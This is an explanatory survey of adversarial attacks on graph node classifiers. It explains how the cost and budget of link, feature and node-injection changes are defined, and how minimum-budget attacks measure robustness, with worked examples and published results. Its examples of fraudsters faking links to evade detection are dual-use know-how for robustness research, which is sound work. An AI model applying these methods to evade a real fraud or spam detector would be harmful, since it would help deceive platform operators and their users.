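# Minimum-budget adversarial attacks on node classifiers: how the cost of changing a graph is defined and minimised

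## How a node classifier uses links, and how changing them alters its answer

A minimum-budget adversarial attack on a node classifier is the lowest-cost set of changes to a graph that makes the classifier mislabel a chosen node. A graph is a set of nodes (such as accounts, papers or products) and the links between them, and a node classifier assigns a class to each node from the node's own features and its links. An attacker can add or delete links, edit features or inject new nodes, and these changes together form a perturbation. A cost function assigns the perturbation a number, which in most papers is the count of changes, and a budget set before the attack caps that number. A node's minimum budget is the lowest cost at which any perturbation succeeds. Researchers use it to measure how robust a classifier is at that node.

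Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) introduced the Nettack method in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, which they presented as the first study of attacks on graphs whose nodes carry features. They studied these attacks because people run node classifiers on web data, where spammers and fraudsters are common and false data is easy to inject.

### The graph and the classifier

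For example, a social network's operator may want to find fraud accounts. The accounts are numbered from 1 to N. The N × N adjacency matrix A has a 1 in row i and column j if accounts i and j share a link, and a 0 otherwise. The feature matrix X has one row per account and one column per feature, such as whether the profile contains a certain word. Staff have labelled a few accounts by hand, and the classifier has to label the rest.

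Links help a node classifier because nodes tend to connect to others of their own kind, which is known as homophily. Fraudsters can also exploit links. In a credit-scoring example from the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020), they fake connections with several high-credit customers to evade the detection model.

Most of the literature attacks graph neural networks (GNNs), and above all the graph convolutional network (GCN) that Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. A GCN layer first mixes each node's features with those of its neighbours. If d_i is the degree of node i, meaning its number of links, and h_i is its current list of features, the mixing step replaces h_i with

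h_i / (d_i + 1) + Σ_j h_j / √((d_i + 1)(d_j + 1)),

where the sum runs over the neighbours j. The "+ 1" appears because every node also counts as its own neighbour. The layer then multiplies the result by a matrix of learned weights and sets negative values to zero, an operation called ReLU. Writing Â for the matrix that performs the mixing for all nodes at once, the usual two-layer GCN is

Z = softmax(Â · ReLU(Â X W₀) · W₁).

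W₀ and W₁ are the learned weights, and softmax turns each node's raw class scores into probabilities that sum to one. Each of the two layers mixes information between linked nodes, so a node's scores depend on the features of nodes up to two links away.

Kipf and Welling also trained the same network with the links removed, which shows how much the links improve its accuracy. On Cora, a graph of scientific papers and their citations, accuracy was 81.5% with links and 55.1% without. On two other citation graphs, it was 70.3% and 46.5% for Citeseer, and 79.0% and 71.4% for Pubmed. The model learned from only 20 labelled papers per class. Falsifying the links could remove roughly the 26 points of accuracy that they add on Cora.

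### What one new link does

ReLU makes the effect of a single link awkward to trace. Zügner and colleagues therefore dropped it. Without ReLU the two weight matrices merge into one, W, and the model becomes

softmax(Â²XW).

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks*, later tested this linearised form as a classifier. It was almost as accurate as their GCN on Cora (81.0% against 81.4%) and Pubmed (78.9% against 79.0%), and a point better on Citeseer. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020) uses the same simplification, which saves much of the training time and memory on large graphs because Â²X can be computed once, in advance.

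In the linearised form, XW gives each node a row of class scores computed from its own features alone. The scores of a target node v are a weighted sum of these rows. The weights are in row v of Â², and adding a link changes them.

The effect of adding a link depends on the target's degree, the number of links it has. Suppose a fraud account with one link adds a second, to a reputable account, and for simplicity each of its neighbours ends up with three links. In one round of mixing, the new neighbour gets weight 1/√(3 · 4), about 0.29. The account's own features get 0.33 and the old neighbour gets 0.29, so the new neighbour contributes roughly 32% of the total weight. If the account starts with 50 links instead, the fifty-first neighbour gets 1/√(52 · 4), about 0.07, which is 2% of the total. The new neighbour's weight shrinks with the square root of the degree, while the combined weight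 of the old neighbours grows with it, so the new neighbour's share is roughly inversely proportional to the degree.

In the same invented case, suppose that the account's own features and each genuine neighbour count one point towards "fraud", and each fake neighbour counts one point towards "honest". After a single round of mixing, the account that started with one link needs a budget of three fake links to be classified as honest, while the account that started with 50 needs 52.

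The gap in raw weight is wider after two rounds. Let D be a node's degree plus one after the change. If v and its new neighbour u have no neighbours in common, u enters v's scores with weight (1/D_v + 1/D_u) / √(D_v D_u). In the example, that is 0.17 for the small account and just under 0.02 for the large one. The weight is larger when u has few links, because D_u is then small. The new link also lets u's other neighbours affect v's scores, because they are now two steps from v.

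Experiments show a similar pattern. After Nettack's changes, the classifier still got 0.3% of targets with one to five links right, and 5% of targets with more than 100. These figures, the best known, understate the effect of degree because Zügner and colleagues allowed each target a budget of its degree plus two, so a node with 100 links faced up to 102 changes. *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) let the number of changes vary freely from node to node and found that it rose with degree on Cora and Citeseer. Many nodes were still misclassified after fewer changes than half their number of neighbours, so real nodes are often much easier to attack than those in the invented case.

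### The margin, in three versions

How easily link changes alter a node's predicted class depends on both its degree and how close it starts to the boundary between two classes. The usual measure of closeness is the margin, which is the score of the node's correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. The margin is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong.

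Zhang and colleagues compute the margin from probabilities, while others use logits, the raw scores before softmax. For node 352 of Cora, Zhang and colleagues' GCN gives the correct class a probability of 0.8571 and the most likely of the six wrong classes 0.0550, so the probability margin is 0.80. Softmax exponentiates each logit and divides the results by the same sum, so the difference between two logits equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The logit margin for node 352 is therefore about 2.75.

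The two versions of the margin always have the same sign but not the same size. A probability margin can never exceed 1, so it barely grows once a prediction is confident. With two classes, probability margins of 0.98 and 0.998 look almost identical, but the corresponding logit margins are 4.6 and 6.9, and the second node may be much harder to flip. A single paper can use both versions. Nettack's search maximises a gap in log-probabilities, while the plots of its results show a gap in probabilities.

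Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Efficient Partial Graph Adversarial Attack*, use a third version of the margin, the highest logit minus the second highest, because their attacker does not know the true labels of the test nodes. They use it, along with degree, to pick targets. This margin is never negative, even for a node that the attack has already flipped or that the classifier got wrong from the start. It therefore measures how confident the classifier is, but not whether an attack has worked.

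The word "correct" has a related ambiguity. Zügner and colleagues let the class under attack be either the true label or the classifier's original prediction. A node that the classifier already mislabels has a minimum budget of zero if that class is the true label, but may need a large budget if it is the original prediction.

### When the attacker acts and what the attacker knows

An evasion attack changes the graph after training and leaves the model's weights unchanged. A poisoning attack changes the graph before the model trains or retrains on it. Jin and colleagues write both as one optimisation problem that differs only in whether the clean or the altered graph determines the weights.

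Zügner and colleagues consider evasion unrealistic for node classification, because the classifier usually trains on the same graph whose remaining nodes it must label, so any change reaches the training data. This objection is fair where the operator retrains often, but weaker where a trained model stays in service for a while. Evasion also has a large advantage for measurement, because the minimum budget is a definite number when the weights are fixed, whereas retraining moves the boundary a little differently each time. Zhang and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues mainly study evasion. Retraining seems to matter less for whether direct attacks work at all, since Nettack flipped almost every target it attacked directly even when Zügner and colleagues retrained the GCN afterwards, averaging over ten runs.

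Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the model's weights, its training data and the labels. A grey-box attacker typically knows the training labels but not the weights. A black-box attacker knows neither the weights nor the training labels, and can only look at the graph and query the model. The definition of a black-box attacker is inconsistent even within the survey by Jin and colleagues, where the attacker can see output scores in one description but not in another.

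A grey-box attacker usually trains a surrogate for the hidden model, finds changes that fool the surrogate, and hopes they also fool the hidden model. Nettack uses a linearised GCN as its surrogate, and its changes worked well on other models in most cases. On the version of Cora used in the Nettack paper, a retrained GCN classified 90% of the targets correctly on the clean graph and 1% after the attack. For DeepWalk, which ignores features and learns from links alone, accuracy fell from 82% to 2%. The attack was less effective against another neural network, the column network, on Polblogs, a graph of political blogs, where accuracy fell from 92% to 47%. A cost found on a surrogate therefore applies to that surrogate, and fooling the hidden model may take more or fewer changes.

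The attacker does not need access to the whole graph either. When Zügner and colleagues gave Nettack only the 10% of Cora closest to the target, its direct attacks still did significant damage, although they needed fewer changes with the full graph.

### One target or many, near or far

A local attack aims at one node. A global attack aims to lower accuracy across many nodes under one shared budget, often a percentage of all links. Zhu and colleagues give 5% as an example, which is about 250 links on Cora. Jin and colleagues call the two kinds "targeted" and "untargeted", but "local" and "global" are less ambiguous because "targeted" can also mean forcing a prediction into one particular wrong class.

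The attacker may also lack control of the target. A direct attack changes the target's own links or features. In what Zügner and colleagues call an influencer attack, the attacker can change only other nodes. For example, a fraudster might hijack some accounts to change the label of another account that he does not control. This can work because, under the mixing formula, editing a neighbour's features changes the target's input, and adding links to a neighbour changes its degree and so its weight in the mix. With a fixed two-layer GCN, a change that touches no node within two links of the target has no effect on it. Under poisoning, distant changes can still affect the target through the model's retrained weights.

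Attacks are much weaker when they make changes at a target's neighbours rather than at the target itself. Zügner and colleagues limited their influencer attack to five random neighbours of each target and gave it the same budget as the direct attack, the target's degree plus two. The retrained GCN still classified 67% of the targets correctly on Cora, compared with 1% after direct attacks, and 86% on Polblogs, compared with 6%.

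### The test graphs

Nearly all these numbers come from a handful of graphs. Researchers usually keep only the largest connected component, the biggest piece of the graph in which a path of links joins every pair of nodes. The sizes below are from Zhang and colleagues, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Graph | Nodes | Links | Features | Classes | Average links per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
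| Cora | 2,485 | 5,069 | 1,433 | 7 | 4.1 |
| Citeseer | 2,110 | 3,668 | 3,703 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Polblogs | 1,222 | 16,724 | none | 2 | 27.4 |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 44,325 | 500 | 3 | 4.5 |

Unlike the other datasets, Polblogs has no node features, so the classifier can use only links. Each blog has on average about seven times as many links as a paper in Cora, so adding one link affects the classifier's answer less.

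The same dataset name can refer to different graphs in different papers. Zügner and colleagues' "Cora" is Cora-ML, with 2,810 nodes and 7,981 links, and their Citeseer has the same 2,110 nodes as in the table but 3,757 links. Kipf and Welling used the whole of Cora, 2,708 papers, including those outside the largest component. They trained on 20 nodes per class, whereas both attack papers set aside 20% of the nodes as labelled and used half of those for training. Budgets that two papers report for "Cora" may therefore come from different graphs and differently trained models.

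The graphs are also small and old. Polblogs records links between blogs around the 2004 US election, and Kipf and Welling credit the three citation graphs to a 2008 article. In 2019, Wu and colleagues classified posts in a Reddit graph with 233,000 nodes and 11.6 million links, so each post had about 100 links on average. An ordinary GCN ran out of memory on that graph. A typical paper in Cora has around four links, so if an attacker adds two, a third of the paper's links are the attacker's. Few accounts on a large platform are that exposed, so a minimum budget of one or two links on Cora is weak evidence of how many links an attacker would have to change to disguise such an account.

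## What a change to the graph costs

To say that a classifier fails after two link changes is to assume that any two links cost the attacker the same. A cost function makes such assumptions explicit. It is zero if the graph stays as it is, and it never falls when the attacker makes a further change. Most papers use additive costs, in which each change has a price and the cost of a perturbation is the sum:

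cost = Σ prices of links added or deleted + Σ prices of features changed + Σ prices of nodes injected.

A change that the attacker cannot make has, in effect, an infinite cost. Zügner and colleagues allow only changes that touch a chosen set of attacker nodes. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, divide the possible links into fixed ones and "fragile" ones, which the attacker can add or remove. They then compute certificates, which prove that no perturbation within a stated budget changes a node's predicted class. For the same classifier, they certified a much larger share of nodes when the attacker could only delete links than when the attacker could also add them. A node's measured robustness therefore depends on the costs assigned to changes as well as on the model.

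### Unit prices

The simplest cost function charges 1 for every link added or deleted. If A is the original adjacency matrix and A′ the altered one, the number of entries in which they differ is called the L0 norm of the change, written ‖A′ − A‖₀. In an undirected graph, the link between u and v appears twice in the matrix, at (u, v) and at (v, u). Flipping one link therefore changes two entries, and the norm is twice the number of flipped links. To count each link once, authors either halve the norm or sum over only half of the matrix:

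Σ_{u<v} |A_uv − A′_uv| ≤ Δ,

where Δ is the budget. Nettack uses this sum for links, and *Attacking and Securing Community Detection* (2025) still uses it for attacks on algorithms that find groups in a graph.

Papers differ in what they count as one unit of budget. *ATEX-CF* (2026), a method for explaining a prediction by finding graph changes that would reverse it, writes its budget as an L0 norm but equates the norm with the number of added and deleted links. Its budget of 20 therefore allows 20 link changes, whereas the same formula applied to the full symmetric matrix would allow 10. Bojchevski and Günnemann work with directed graphs, so connecting two nodes in both directions uses 2 units. In *Blackknife* (2026), which attacks graphs with several types of node or link, one unit covers one deletion and one addition, so a budget of 5 allows as many link changes as a budget of 10 in Nettack.

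Unit costs don't account for whether a link is added or deleted, or who is at the other end. A fraudster can probably drop one of his own contacts with a click, but adding a link to a respected customer may require that customer's consent.

### Pricing a word like a link

Nettack can also change features, and Zügner and colleagues put both kinds of change under one cap:

Σ_u Σ_i |X_ui − X′_ui| + Σ_{u<v} |A_uv − A′_uv| ≤ Δ.

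Every feature is 0 or 1, so the first sum is the number of features flipped. The formula counts flipping one feature the same as changing one link. On Cora-ML, where a feature records whether a word occurs in a paper's abstract, adding a word therefore counts as much as adding a citation. This is hard to defend as a measure of effort, because an author can reword his own abstract alone but needs other authors to cite him.

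Link and feature changes also differ in effect. In Nettack's linearised surrogate, flipping feature i of node u changes the gap between two class scores by u's weight in the target's scores times the difference between two entries of the weight matrix W. Adding a link brings in the new neighbour's whole row of class scores, which depends on all of that neighbour's features. In tests on the surrogate, link changes moved the scores more than feature changes did. Combining both was most effective and flipped a target with around three changes.

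Wang, Li and Zhou (2022), in *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, say that an attacker must change 100 features on average to match the effect of changing five links. They attribute this figure to the Nettack paper, whose text does not state it, so it is weak evidence. If the figure were right, changing one link would have the same effect as changing 20 features. The attacker would also need to compare the costs of the two changes. If changing a feature cost less than a twentieth as much as changing a link, the attacker would do better to change features, even though each link has a much larger effect.

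Equal costs also affect how Nettack searches. At each step it makes the single change that most raises the target's wrong-class score. This is reasonable when all changes cost 1, but with unequal costs a search would have to weigh each change's gain against its cost. A minimum budget found under the joint cap therefore cannot simply be converted to other costs afterwards, because a different perturbation may then have the lowest total cost.

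### Unequal prices

The mildest departure from unit prices is to charge one price for additions and another for deletions. *ATEX-CF* uses the constraint

C · (links added) + (links deleted) ≤ κ,

because some changes are less plausible than others. In a citation network, for example, a link between two papers may be impossible to add after publication. With κ = 20 on Cora, the price of an addition, C, ranged from 0.5 to 21. At 0.5 the budget would pay for 40 additions, while at 21 it would not pay for one. As C rose, the search moved towards deletions and eventually used nothing else, and very lopsided prices made the explanations worse. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) adds separate prices for insertion and deletion to Bojchevski and Günnemann's certificates, so unequal prices are compatible with proofs as well as with attacks.

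A more general scheme gives every pair of nodes its own price. Wang and Gong (2019), in *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure*, had already compared equal prices with two unequal schemes. Wang, Li and Zhou use pair-by-pair prices in a black-box attack that changes only the target's own links. For each other node u, let s_u be 1 if the attacker flips the link between u and the target, and 0 otherwise, and let c_u be the price of that flip. The attacker tries to lower the target's margin subject to two caps:

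Σ_u s_u ≤ B and Σ_u c_u s_u ≤ C.

B limits the number of links and C limits their total cost. If B is 5 and C is 10, the attacker can choose five links that cost 2 each but only two that cost 5 each, so a less effective link may be the better choice if it costs less. The paper describes this as a type of knapsack problem, in which the most valuable items must be packed under a weight limit. The problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case quickly.

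In the experiments, each link's cost was a random number between 1 and 5. The default caps on the citation graphs were B = 5 links and a total cost of C = 25. Five links can never cost more than 25, so under these defaults the cost cap has no effect and the attack is an ordinary unit-cost attack. The same is true of the tests that varied the number of queries, where B was 2 and C was still 25.

Wang and colleagues also ran one experiment on a GCN in which the cost limit C did affect the results. For B = 2, 4 and 6, the success rate rose with C and then levelled off once C reached 10, 20 and 30 respectively. At those values, the attacker can change any B links, even if each has the maximum cost. When C was lower, allowing more link changes did not always help. On Citeseer with C = 20, for example, raising B from 4 to 6 brought no improvement.

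The Citeseer result is a little odd, because six links with random prices between 1 and 5 cost 18 on average, so most sets of six would fit under a cap of 20. The printed algorithm does not explain this. It applies the price cap to a relaxed problem in which the attacker may flip a fraction of a link, then rounds by flipping the B links with the largest fractions, without checking their combined price. Six links at a price of 5, each half flipped, cost 15 before rounding and 30 after, so it is unclear whether every successful perturbation stayed under the cap C.

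### Budgets that scale with the graph or the node

Many papers scale the budget with the size of the graph or the target's degree instead of using a fixed number. Zhu and colleagues say that percentage caps are widely used in global attacks, partly because the caps limit computation.

A cap of 5% allows 253 changes on Cora and 836 on Polblogs. Polblogs has half as many nodes, so this is one change for every ten nodes on Cora and about two for every three on Polblogs. If every changed link counts the same, the Polblogs budget is more than three times as large, though the two budgets could arguably be treated as equal because a single link matters less on the denser Polblogs. Results at 5% on the two graphs compare how the classifiers respond to proportional damage, but they are weak evidence of which graph can be attacked with fewer changes.

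Percentage budgets also allow an unrealistic number of changes on large graphs. On the Reddit graph described earlier, with 11.6 million links, 5% would be 580,000 changes. Few attackers could make that many, and a platform would have many chances to notice them.

For local attacks, the budget often depends on the target's degree d. Zügner and colleagues set it to d + 2 because nodes with many links are harder to attack. Bojchevski and Günnemann give the same reason for a different rule, max(d − 11 + s, 0), where s sets the strength of the attack. The table shows the budget each rule allows.

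| Links at the node | d + 2 | max(d − 11 + s, 0) with s = 5 | max(d − 11 + s, 0) with s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 27 | 29 | 21 | 26 |
| 100 | 102 | 94 | 99 |

A budget of d + 2 is generous at every degree, because the attacker can delete all of the target's links and add two new ones unless a separate constraint prevents it. The other rule is much stricter for nodes with few links. In the version of Cora-ML that Bojchevski and Günnemann use, a node has 2.8 outgoing links on average, so at s = 5 most nodes have a budget of zero. An attacker can still affect such a node by changing links elsewhere, but part of its certified robustness comes from the budget rule and not from the classifier.

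Both rules make budgets hard to compare across nodes. If an attack flips 95% of targets with a budget of d + 2, readers can't tell whether a flip took two changes or 50. Using a degree-based budget also means assuming that difficulty rises in step with degree, which a robustness measurement ought to test.

### Caps on the whole graph and on each node

A global cap limits all the changes made to a graph, and a per-node cap limits the changes at any one node. Bojchevski and Günnemann define both. Let E be the original set of links and Ẽ the altered set, and let E^v and Ẽ^v be the links in each set that start at node v. A perturbation is allowed if

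(links in Ẽ but not E) + (links in E but not Ẽ) ≤ B

and, for every node v,

(links in Ẽ^v but not E^v) + (links in E^v but not Ẽ^v) ≤ b_v.

The global cap B represents the attacker's total resources. The per-node caps b_v limit changes at each node, because changing many links at a single node may be undesirable, for instance if it attracts attention. Either cap has no effect if it is set high enough.

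Per-node caps alone can permit a very large attack. With s = 10, the rule in the table lets the attacker change all but one of the links at each node. Over the 2,995 nodes and 8,416 links of Cora-ML, these allowances add up to at least 5,421 changes, nearly two thirds of the number of links. When Bojchevski and Günnemann added a global cap in a test where the attacker could only delete links, they could certify more nodes.

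The kind of cap also affects how hard the problem is. Bojchevski and Günnemann study classifiers whose scores are a linear function of personalised PageRank, which measures how often a random walk that keeps restarting at a given node visits each of the others. With per-node caps only, their algorithm finds the exact worst case efficiently, because it can pick the best b_v changes at each node independently of changes elsewhere. Under a global cap, changes at one node leave fewer for the others, and the problem becomes NP-hard. In that case they compute a lower bound on the worst-case margin, which can prove that a node is safe but cannot always show that it is unsafe.

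The effect of a per-node cap also depends on which node a link counts against. In this directed setting, it counts against the node where it starts. If a thousand fake accounts all followed the same target, each would use one unit of its own cap and none of the target's. For an undirected graph, an author has to decide whether a new link counts against one end or both.

### Injected nodes

An attacker often lacks permission to change existing records but can open new accounts. Injection attacks model this by adding nodes while leaving the original nodes, features and links unchanged. They need a different kind of cost because a new node has no earlier links or features to compare with its current ones.

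Liu, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective*, set three limits. The attacker may inject at most Δ nodes, each injected node may have between 1 and b links, and each of its features must lie between the lowest and highest feature values in the original graph. In the experiments, Δ was 1%, 3% or 5% of the number of nodes, and b was the graph's average degree.

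These limits are looser than they sound. Each link has two ends, so the average degree is twice the number of links divided by the number of nodes. Injecting 5% more nodes, each with the average degree, can therefore increase the number of links by up to 10%. On Cora, this is 124 new nodes with about 500 links, about twice as many as a 5% cap on link changes allows.

On Cora, averaged over three undefended models, accuracy under attack was 95.6% with the 1% cap, 88.1% with 3% and 81.5% with 5%. The paper calls this test accuracy, but some of its Citeseer entries are 100%, and a GCN normally gets about 70% on that dataset. The figures therefore probably cover only nodes that the models classified correctly before the attack. The loss of accuracy was almost proportional to the number of injected nodes.

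In *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks*, Lan and Yuan (2026) attack one target at a time. They also cap nodes, links per node and features, but their feature cap limits how many of the new node's features can be greater than zero. In the main comparison, the attacker could inject one node with one link, which had to go to the target. The table shows the percentage of targets that a GCN misclassified.

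| Graph | No attack | Random injection | Lan and Yuan's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 19.8 | 23.7 | 63.8 |
| Citeseer | 31.6 | 37.0 | 74.0 |
| Cora-ML | 21.5 | 22.8 | 58.9 |
| Pubmed | 23.7 | 62.8 | 88.8 |

The GCN already misclassified about a fifth of the Cora targets before the attack (first column), so one node and one link account for 44 percentage points of the 63.8% in the last column. The misclassification rate also varied with the classifier, and the same attack on Cora reached 69.1% against a linearised GCN and 51.1% against a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. When Lan and Yuan raised the node, link or feature budget, the rate rose and then levelled off.

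On Pubmed, adding a random node produced most of the attack's effect. The number of nodes and links added was the same as on Cora, so something else must explain the difference. One possible explanation is that Pubmed's features are continuous, which gives an injected node more room to differ from ordinary ones.

The feature cap limits the number of active features, but Lan and Yuan enforce it only loosely during training. They penalise the attack when the sum of the new node's feature values exceeds the cap, so 100 features with a value of 0.1 add up to only 10. The generated values also lie strictly between 0 and 1, so every feature is active under the stated definition unless a later step rounds the values. Even the limit on the sum can be exceeded whenever the gain outweighs the penalty.

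Separate caps also make a minimum budget hard to define. An attack on one target might succeed by adding either one node with three links or two nodes with one link each. The first option uses fewer nodes and the second fewer links, so which costs less depends on their relative prices. Without a common price scale for nodes, links and features, there is no single minimum cost, only a set of combinations that succeed and in which no item can be reduced without increasing another.

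### Continuous features

With 0/1 features, the cost is the number of changes. Continuous features can change by any amount, and there are several ways to measure the total change. The L0 norm counts the features that changed. The L1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. The L∞ norm is the largest single change, which image attacks commonly limit by capping how much any pixel may change.

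These measures can rank the same perturbations differently. Changing four features by 0.5 each has a cost of 4 under L0, 2 under L1, 1 under L2 and 0.5 under L∞. Changing one feature by 2 has a cost of 1 under L0 and 2 under all the others. The single large change therefore has the lower cost under L0, the four small changes have the lower cost under L2 and L∞, and the two costs are equal under L1.

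Liu and colleagues in effect use L0 with limits on the range of feature values. They start with a copy of the target's features, change a fixed number K of them, and move each of these to the lowest or highest value in the graph, whichever is farther away. This keeps the search small, but makes each change as large as the range permits. A new account that copies its target's features exactly counts as zero feature changes under this scheme.

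The cost also depends on the features' units, except under L0. If one feature is an account's age in days and another is its balance in dollars, switching to cents multiplies the cost of every change to the balance by 100, even though the attack is the same. Rescaling features to a common range avoids this, but assumes that moving across the whole range is equally hard for each feature. Nettack's joint formula would have the same problem with continuous features, because its feature sum would become an L1 norm and the weight of a feature change relative to a link change would depend on the units.

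### What attackers pay for

Real attackers pay for accounts, access to the model and time. Cost functions over perturbations include these expenses only indirectly. Under unit prices, ten fake links from one account cost the same as ten links from ten accounts, although the ten accounts probably take more money and work. Modelling the cost of controlling accounts requires a separate cost function, where the attacker pays once for an account and can then use it repeatedly.

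The sum leaves out queries, which Wang and colleagues cap separately, at 50 per target by default. They report that a competing attack based on reinforcement learning needed 1.5 to 3 times as many queries for similar success. Another competitor, which estimates the effect of every possible link in turn, needs two queries per node in each round, or 5,416 per round on their 2,708-node version of Cora. If the operator charges for queries or blocks heavy users, an attack that finds a two-link perturbation after thousands of queries may cost more than one that finds a four-link perturbation after 50.

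None of the works discussed in this section uses measured costs. Most set the cost of every change to 1, *ATEX-CF* tries a range of values, and Wang and colleagues draw costs at random while noting that real ones depend on the application. Results at unit cost are still informative if the real costs can be bounded. Suppose a node's minimum budget is k changes at unit cost, and every change really costs between p and q. Any successful perturbation contains at least k changes, so it costs at least p · k, and one with exactly k changes costs at most q · k. If each change costs between 1 and 5, a node that takes three changes to flip has a true minimum cost between 3 and 15.

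## A fixed budget and a minimum budget are different problems

A fixed-budget attack caps the cost of changing the graph, for example at five changes, and pushes a node as far as possible towards the wrong class. A minimum-budget attack, which is useful for measuring robustness, minimises the cost of getting the node misclassified. Both problems use the same cost function and the same margin.

Let δ be a perturbation, c(δ) its cost, and m(δ) the target's margin once the attacker has applied it. The fixed-budget problem is

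minimise m(δ) subject to c(δ) ≤ Δ,

and the minimum-budget problem is

minimise c(δ) subject to m(δ) < 0.

The fixed-budget problem yields a margin, which may still be positive when the budget runs out. The minimum-budget problem yields the lowest cost of a successful perturbation, called the node's minimum budget, which is infinite if no permitted perturbation succeeds.

Zhang and colleagues state both problems for link changes, and describe all earlier attacks on graph links as fixed-budget attacks. *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (2019) is a typical example, minimising a per-node loss under a cap on changed links. The attack has one variable for every pair of nodes, or about 3.1 million on Cora. One of its losses, based on an image attack by Carlini and Wagner, stops falling once the margin reaches −κ, for a chosen κ ≥ 0. With κ = 0, pushing a flipped node further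 does not lower the loss, but neither does undoing changes, so the attack may still use its whole budget.

A minimum-budget perturbation often leaves the node just across the decision boundary, and retraining the model can undo it. Zhang and colleagues therefore also consider a stricter version of the problem that requires a margin below −γ. (Their printed constraint lacks the minus sign, which would make it looser.) When they raised γ from 0 to 0.2 on Cora and Citeseer, retrained models classified fewer of the targets correctly, but the attack needed more changes. An attacker who expects retraining therefore has a reason to make more changes than the minimum.

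### One budget for every node

Suppose three nodes have minimum budgets of 1, 3 and 8 changes. A fixed budget of 3 per node is enough for the first two but not the third, and leaves two changes unused on the first. Raising the budget to 8 per node is enough for all three, but allows 24 changes in total when only 12 are needed.

Degree-based budgets do not remove this mismatch, because they do not depend on a node's margin. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) assumes in one of its proofs that the required budget grows on average with this margin.

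Zhang and colleagues' experiments show both kinds of error. They attacked 250 Cora nodes classified by APPNP, a GNN that keeps more of each node's original features than a GCN does. Two fixed-budget attacks were allowed as many changes to each target as it had links. One used 777 changes in total and left 25.6% of the targets correctly classified, and the other used 796 and left 10%. Their minimum-budget attack, MiBTack, made APPNP misclassify all 250 with 507 changes. The fixed-budget attacks may have failed on some nodes because of a poor search rather than too small a budget, but the comparison does show that they used many changes where fewer would do.

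A single budget also gives an incomplete picture of a classifier. If every node's minimum budget is known, accuracy under attack at any budget Δ is simply

ρ(Δ) = share of nodes whose minimum budget exceeds Δ.

A minimum-budget attack on images needs only one run per image to draw the whole curve of accuracy against budget, while a fixed-budget attack gives one point on it. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor et al., 2021) gives this as the main advantage of minimum-budget attacks.

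The choice of fixed budget can decide which classifier looks better. Suppose every node has a minimum budget of 2 under classifier A, while under classifier B 40% of nodes have a minimum budget of 1 and the rest have 5. At a budget of 1, A has 100% accuracy and B has 60%. At a budget of 2, A drops to 0% and B stays at 60%.

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) found such reversals among image classifiers built to resist attack. When they changed the budget from its usual benchmark value, 17 models on the CIFAR-10 image set shifted by at least five places in the L2 ranking, and all ten models on the larger ImageNet set shifted by at least two under L∞. Rankings of node classifiers may be at least as sensitive, because a budget of one link cannot be increased without at least doubling it.

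### How the two problems are linked

Let F(Δ) be the set of perturbations that cost at most Δ. Raising Δ only adds perturbations to this set, so F(2) is contained in F(3), and so on. The lowest margin that any perturbation in F(Δ) achieves therefore never rises as Δ grows.

Suppose a solver always finds that lowest margin. If the margin is negative at some Δ, then some successful perturbation costs at most Δ, so the minimum budget is at most Δ. Conversely, once Δ reaches the cost of the lowest-cost successful perturbation, F(Δ) contains that perturbation and the lowest margin is negative. The minimum budget is therefore the smallest Δ at which an exact fixed-budget solver succeeds.

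The argument depends on the cap being "at most Δ". If an attack must use exactly Δ, the sets are no longer nested, and a forced extra change can increase the margin again.

With an exact solver, one could find the minimum budget by binary search, which halves the remaining range with each run. A node in Cora has 2,484 possible links to flip, so 12 runs would be enough. But exact solvers are rarely practical. Checking every set of two flips at one node means about 3.1 million cases, and every set of three about 2.6 billion.

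Researchers therefore run a heuristic attack at each budget the search tries. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) does this to compare fixed-budget and minimum-budget attacks on images. It doubles the budget after a failure or halves it after a success until it has one budget that fails and one that succeeds, then runs a binary search between them. Each image gets ten search steps, which share 2,000 queries to the model.

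Zhang and colleagues call searching over budgets for each node "unbearable in practice". This seems too strong for Cora, where their attack on a GCN needed 330 changes for 250 nodes, or 1.3 per node. Trying budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on would usually take only one or two runs. The objection is stronger for Polblogs, where the attack averaged about eight changes per node.

### A worked example

In a simple example, a classifier averages a node's own score, +2, with those of its three neighbours, +2, +1 and +1. The scores sum to 6, and the classifier gets the node wrong if the sum is negative. A real GCN would also weight each neighbour by degree. The attacker can delete any of the three links, or add links to other nodes that each score −3. The table shows the lowest sum the attacker can reach at each budget, first when every change counts as 1 towards the budget, and then when an addition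 counts as 3 and a deletion as 1.

| Budget | Lowest sum at unit prices | Lowest sum if additions cost 3 and deletions 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | −3 | 2 |
| 4 | −6 | 1 |
| 5 | −9 | 0 |
| 6 | −12 | −1 |
| 7 | −15 | −2 |

If each change counts as 1, the minimum budget is 3, because two additions only bring the sum to 0, which is not negative. Either three additions or two additions and one deletion will work. A fixed-budget attack with Δ = 7 would bring the sum to −15, but that result would not show that three changes were enough.

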